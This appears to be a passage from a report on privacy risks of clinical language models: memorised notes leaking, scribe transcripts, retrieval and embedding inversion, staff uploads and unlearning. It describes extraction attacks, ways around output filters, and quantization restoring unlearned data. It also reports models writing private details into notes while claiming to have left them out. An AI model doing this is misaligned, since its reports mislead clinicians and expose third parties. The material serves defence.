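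If a model reveals identifiable or easily linked details from limited information, Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest restricting access, limiting the number of queries, keeping logs and monitoring for extraction attempts. They consider unrestricted query services, downloadable weights and open fine-tuning services riskier. Developers should keep testing after release and restrict access if they find a new leak.

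The categories are sometimes hard to apply. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks for a triage note about a woman in her 30s, seen at a named hospital in March 2024 with certain findings. The model returns text close to a real note, and the patient has posted matching clues online. Tonekaboni and colleagues class this as a leak that needs no patient-specific information. But if the user took the details from her posts, the same request belongs in the bottom row. A developer therefore has to consider both what a prompt contains and where its details came from.

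The second axis can also understate the harm. If a man enters his former wife's appointment details and the model answers that the patient has HIV, he knows whom the answer describes even though it names nobody. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that harm depends on the sensitivity of the information and the recipient's knowledge as well as on identifiability. A developer could place the leak on that axis according to what the recipient knows after reading the answer, and rate sensitivity separately.

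The framework supports different controls for the models above. An attacker needs the start of a note to make Me-LLaMA copy it. Most people who hold such a fragment are already approved MIMIC users, so releasing the model under MIMIC's access conditions fits the risk. The model Ronaghi and colleagues built from identifiable notes leaks when prompted with an appointment reminder, which many relatives could find, so giving its weights to hundreds of approved researchers would be hard to defend.

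### What gated access prevents

Licence agreements mainly deter people who have something to lose. PhysioNet's licence forbids users to try to identify patients or to share their access, and a researcher who breaks it risks their career. Such agreements do much less to stop someone who lies on the application or steals the weights from an approved user's computer.

UK Biobank's experience suggests that approving recipients is not enough to keep data secure. According to medConfidential, a fierce critic of UK Biobank, copies of the biobank's data have appeared online, and its supposedly closed analysis platform had a function for downloading data. Gated weights have the same weakness, since the developer depends on every recipient's security.

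Limiting how many questions each account can ask a model hinders mass extraction far more than it hinders someone seeking information about one patient, such as a former spouse. Suppose a model reveals a patient's diagnosis in 1% of its answers and each account can ask 100 questions a day. An attacker interested in one patient needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the diagnosis, which takes three days. Doing the same for 25,000 patients takes 7.5 million questions, or about 205 years. The attacker could cut that to 75 days with 1,000 accounts, so the developer also has to verify who opens them.

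Logs can expose an account that enters hundreds of names, and after a leak they show who received the information. But a person who asks a few questions about one patient looks much like an ordinary user. The logs also contain any patient details users type in, so the developer has to protect them as carefully as other medical records.

### What gated access costs

Some access controls limit research more than others. Researchers who obtain gated weights can repeat a developer's tests and run new ones, which is how Li and colleagues measured copying by Me-LLaMA. Outsiders can't do this with NYUTron, so they have to trust the hospital's account of the model's accuracy and leakage.

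Nobody outside the environment has seen checked results from the national Foresight model, although NHS England credits it in a case study with "significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery". An earlier version trained at two NHS trusts did produce published results, so medConfidential goes too far in arguing that the researchers must either produce checked results or admit that their publicity had no basis. But the earlier results don't show how well the national model works, and during the pause even its developers can't continue the evaluation.

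For hospitals, the terms of use can matter more than the application process. PhysioNet charges nothing for access, but its licence allows only scientific research. A small hospital could study Me-LLaMA under that licence but could not use it to write discharge summaries. A non-commercial licence creates a similar problem for a hospital that relies on a software company to install and maintain its systems. These restrictions affect small hospitals most because they can't train their own models.

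A developer could instead run the model on its own computers and let poorer hospitals query it at low cost. The hospitals would not need powerful computers, and the developer could withdraw the model if someone found a leak. But each hospital would have to send its patients' details to the developer, and would lose access if its internet connection failed or the developer ended the service.

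## What risks remain when a model is used inside a hospital?

Keeping a clinical language model on a hospital's own computers prevents outsiders from downloading and attacking it. But staff still query the model, and its output goes into charts that patients, insurers and other doctors read. One patient's details can reach the wrong reader through the model's weights, the text staff give it, or a database it searches. Staff can also paste records into an outside company's tool, as happened in the best-documented incidents of 2026.

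### One patient's details in another patient's note

Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the first risk with two invented scenarios. In one, a hospital buys a note-writing model fine-tuned on discharge summaries that still contained identifiers. A clinician writing Patient A's discharge note begins a line about cardiology follow-up and accepts the model's suggestion for the rest. The suggestion contains a doctor's name, a phone number and the name of Patient B, all copied from B's summary. The leak happens without an attack, after the clinician types only a few routine words.

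The error affects both patients. B's name is now in a chart that A can read, and A may call the wrong cardiologist. Clinicians could also copy the line into A's later notes before anyone notices the mistake.

In the other, less clear-cut scenario, a model drafts a timeline for a woman with a very high D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, and other unusual results. The timeline includes a rare sequence of tests and medicines that may come from an earlier patient's record. A suggestion to check for a clot in the lung would be ordinary medical reasoning, but the doctor can't tell whether the model inferred, invented or copied this longer account unless someone searches the training notes. If it stays in the chart, other doctors may treat her based on another patient's history.

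There is little evidence on how often this happens. Szep and colleagues ran the closest test and recovered few names. However, their models had learned to write plans without names, while the model in the first scenario learned to write lines that include them.

Removing identifiers before fine-tuning would prevent most leaks of the first kind. The hospital could also have software compare every name and phone number in a draft with the current patient's chart and flag any that don't appear there. Neither measure would catch the copied clotting history.

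### Staff who can query the model but not open the chart

Record systems limit who can open a chart and log each time someone does. A model trained on all the charts applies no such limits to what it has memorized. Any receptionist can see, on the booking screen, the appointment details that made the attacks by Ronaghi and colleagues so successful. A receptionist who isn't allowed to read clinical notes could use these details to prompt a leaky model to draft one, and the chart's access log would not record the request.

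Many employees can misuse patient records more simply by looking them up. In a case that did not involve AI, Jackson Health System in Miami dismissed an employee who had looked up patients' names, addresses and clinical details to promote his own healthcare business. A model that reveals patient information from its training data adds little risk from someone with that much access, but it adds more where access is tightly restricted, as it may be for psychiatric notes or the hospital's own employees' medical records. The hospital can leave those records out of training, limit the model to staff who could already open them, and log queries as carefully as it logs chart access.

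A hospital can also run a general model that was never trained on its patients' records and put the relevant chart in the prompt. The weights then contain none of those records, and the record system's permissions control which charts the model receives. The remaining risks come from the prompts, databases and logs.

### Prompts, transcripts and logs

AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, can carry information from the prompt into a note where it doesn't belong. Patients often mention other people, such as a colleague with depression, and a careful doctor leaves such remarks out of the note. Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, tested whether language models also leave them out.

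The researchers took transcripts of ten mock consultations and had GPT-4o-mini add personal information about a relative, friend or colleague that was irrelevant to the patient's care. For each consultation, they used every combination of six relationships and seven topics, including mental health, politics and sex life, which gave 420 transcripts. Six models from 2024 then wrote notes from these transcripts. The table shows the share of notes in which a detector found the added information when the models had to use a standard four-part format.

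| Model | No privacy instruction | Instruction in the prompt | Second step: "preserve privacy" | Second step: keep only what is relevant to care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27% | 13% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 20% | 6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 28% | 21% | 19% | 2% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 24% | 18% | 22% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
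| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 7% | 18% | 3% |

Instructing the model in its prompt to include only information relevant to the patient's care helped every model, but the instruction worked better as a separate editing step after the note was written. A vague request to preserve privacy helped much less, and the smallest model leaked more when given one.

The editing step also removed useful content. After editing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes covered 69% of the facts in the reference notes, down from 82%. A simpler method avoided most of this loss. The team let the models put miscellaneous information in a section called "Other", then deleted that section automatically. Together with the privacy instruction, this reduced Sonnet's leakage to 6%, while its notes still covered 81% of the facts.

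The models often leaked information that they could correctly classify as private. When asked directly whether such details belonged in a patient's record, they correctly answered no at least 83% of the time. A few notes even included a colleague's name and her mental health problems, along with a statement that this information had been left out.

The detector missed some leaks and flagged others wrongly, so small differences in the table mean little. Many of the leaks were mild, such as a mention of someone's yoga. After the more specific editing step, at most 1% of notes contained a leak that gave the person's name or relationship to the patient. Current models may do better than those from 2024. But in real consultations it is harder to decide what to leave out, because a parent's diabetes may belong in the note even if their drinking does not.

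Ambient scribes leave behind a recording or transcript of the conversation, even when the note they produce is perfect. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* warns that lawyers or complaint investigators could request this material, including remarks that a doctor would have left out of the record. Hospitals therefore need to decide whether transcripts are part of the official record, who can read them and when to delete them.

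Chatbots and drafting tools raise similar problems. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, put identifiers in prompts that resembled clinical notes and counted the answers that disclosed personal information. GPT-4o-mini leaked the least, and some medical models leaked more, especially in languages with little training text. These counts need interpretation because a model that repeats a patient's name to her own doctor does no harm, but one that includes her HIV status in a letter to her employer could harm her greatly.

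Information can also leak from one user to another. A model's software saves time by keeping intermediate calculations from recent conversations in memory. Aroua and colleagues warn that if the software separates sessions poorly, a shared assistant could show one patient's details to someone asking about another. Engineers who copy this memory while fixing a fault could also expose whole consultations.

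### Retrieval databases and stored representations

Many hospital tools search a database of notes before answering. The software splits the notes into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts the user's question into an embedding, then adds the passages with the closest embeddings to the prompt.

If the software searches every chart in the hospital, a question about a woman with unusual clotting results will retrieve the most similar passages, which may come from other patients' charts. The software should limit the search to charts the user may open, and usually to the current patient's chart, before it retrieves anything. Telling the model to ignore other patients' passages is weaker protection, because those passages are already in the prompt. Aroua and colleagues also describe attackers who copy a database piece by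 piece through a long series of questions, which is easier when each search returns many passages.

An attacker can often turn embeddings back into text, even though they look anonymous. The attacker trains a program to guess a passage from its embedding, converts the guess into an embedding, compares it with the stolen one, and revises the guess. After many rounds, the guess may match the original. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) used this method to recover 92% of 32-token passages exactly, though longer passages were harder. They also recovered full names from clinical notes.

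This is less surprising given an embedding's size. One with 768 four-byte numbers takes up about 3,000 bytes, while 32 tokens of English take up about 150. The attacker needs access to the program that produced the embeddings, but hospitals often use public programs. A hospital should therefore protect its embeddings as it protects the notes, and delete them when it deletes the notes.

### Records that staff send to outside companies

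In 2026, Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' medical questions. According to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), Monument acted after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. Staff at other US organisations had also sent records to AI tools without approval.

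| Organisation | What staff uploaded | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center | A spreadsheet with patients' names, treatment dates, record numbers and medicines | Had the employee delete the file and conversation, asked the company to delete the data, and alerted 3,182 patients |
| Weill Cornell Medicine | Record numbers, scan dates and clinical details from radiology, without patients' names | Suspended the research, asked for deletion and retrained staff |
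| Loma Linda University Health | A research file with record numbers, birth dates and orthopaedic details | Asked for deletion and began reviewing its policies and training |
| Two Washington State mental health facilities | Patients' details, including case summaries with names and diagnoses at one facility | Had staff delete the uploads and then their ChatGPT accounts |

Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, gives the number of patients affected at Johns Hopkins, and *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) describes the contents of the spreadsheet. Loma Linda University Health (2026) published its own notice. Yam News, a Taiwanese site summarising *The HIPAA Journal*, describes the Weill Cornell and Washington cases. It also cites a survey in which 40% of hospital workers had seen colleagues use unapproved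 AI tools and 20% admitted using them.

In each of these cases, a person disclosed records to a company by uploading them, whether or not the company later trained a model on them. None of the reports describes a model reproducing a patient's record. A company can delete the stored files, but doing so does not change the weights of a model already trained on them.

A lawsuit alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital let the scribe company Abridge take recordings of consultations off-site and use them to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). If a company trains a model on such recordings, the model could leak them to the company's other customers. Even if the allegations are true, they don't show that any model leaked recordings.

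Under HIPAA, a company that handles PHI for a hospital needs a business associate agreement, which limits how it may use the data. OpenEvidence offers such agreements to individual clinicians, but MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* tells staff that these do not cover MaineHealth's data. Pennic (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, that the company now offers agreements with whole institutions. An agreement makes the sharing lawful and lets the hospital hold the company responsible, but the records still leave the hospital's computers.

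Blocking uploads to public chatbots is only a partial solution. USA Health, an Alabama hospital system, stops its own machines from uploading text that looks like protected health information to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but this doesn't cover a doctor's personal phone. Demand is also very high. ICT&health cites a study that counted 271 million queries to OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026. If one query in a thousand contained a patient's details, that would be 271,000 disclosures. Giving staff an approved tool will probably prevent more disclosures than a ban alone, which is a good argument for running a model in-house despite its own risks.

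### After a leak, or when a patient withdraws

When a model reveals the wrong patient's details, the hospital should remove them from every chart they reached and find out where they came from. If they came from a retrieval database, deleting the passage or correcting the permissions fixes the problem immediately. If they came from the model's weights, deleting the original note does not change the model already in use. The same problem arises when a patient withdraws consent after the model has been trained on their notes, even if nothing has leaked.

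#### Filters and retraining

An output filter is the quickest response. It works better inside a hospital than on downloaded weights, because staff can't switch it off. But Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that users may get around filters by asking repeatedly or changing their questions. A filter that blocks Patient B's name would still let through a description of her that neighbours would recognise. Filtering can reduce the harm while the hospital prepares a better remedy, but it does not honour a withdrawal.

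The surest remedy is to retrain without the patient's notes, starting from a version of the model that was not trained on them. How long this takes depends on the stage of training that used the notes. A small fine-tuned model may take a few hours to rebuild, while repeating the pretraining of a model like Lang1 would take about a month. A hospital that expects withdrawals therefore has a reason to use patient notes only in fine-tuning. It could also retrain on a fixed schedule to handle recent withdrawals together, though some patients would then wait months.

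Retraining a model without a patient's notes removes her information only if the hospital knows which versions used those notes and where else her information appears, such as in her baby's chart. The hospital should also repeat its privacy audit after retraining, because removing the most exposed records can make others more vulnerable. If the model was trained with patient-level differential privacy and a small epsilon, it is already close to what it would have been without her data, so there is less to remove. That may or may not satisfy a legal duty to erase her data.

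#### Does unlearning remove the information?

Machine unlearning is meant to produce the same model as retraining without certain passages, but with much less computation. A common method reverses ordinary training on those passages, changing the weights to make the passages less probable. It also trains the model normally on other text to preserve its general abilities. However, the model may stop producing a passage even though its weights still contain the information.

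Szep and colleagues compared unlearning with differential privacy, regularization (which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely) and preference training (which rewards a model for some answers over others). Methods applied after fine-tuning, such as unlearning, generally balanced privacy and accuracy more consistently. Differential privacy greatly reduced leakage in some settings but sometimes made training unstable. The study tested whether a model produced personal details, but not whether someone could recover details the model had stopped producing.

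In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, even though nobody could have guessed these from the facts used in retraining. Most of the information was therefore still in the weights after unlearning.

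An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) studied models that had unlearned news articles and books. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing the weights to four bits each raised that to 83%, because the unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them cancelled much of the change.

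These experiments used public text, and newer methods may work better, but both findings matter because hospitals may compress models to run them on cheaper computers, and many fine-tune them again for new tasks. Either step could unintentionally restore a patient's details. Unlearning may be enough to prevent accidental leaks from a model that staff can only query. It protects patients much less if someone steals the weights, and it gives a patient who has withdrawn little assurance that her data are gone. A hospital that relies on unlearning should repeat its extraction tests on compressed and briefly retrained copies, and check that they recover no more about that patient than about similar patients whose notes the model never saw.
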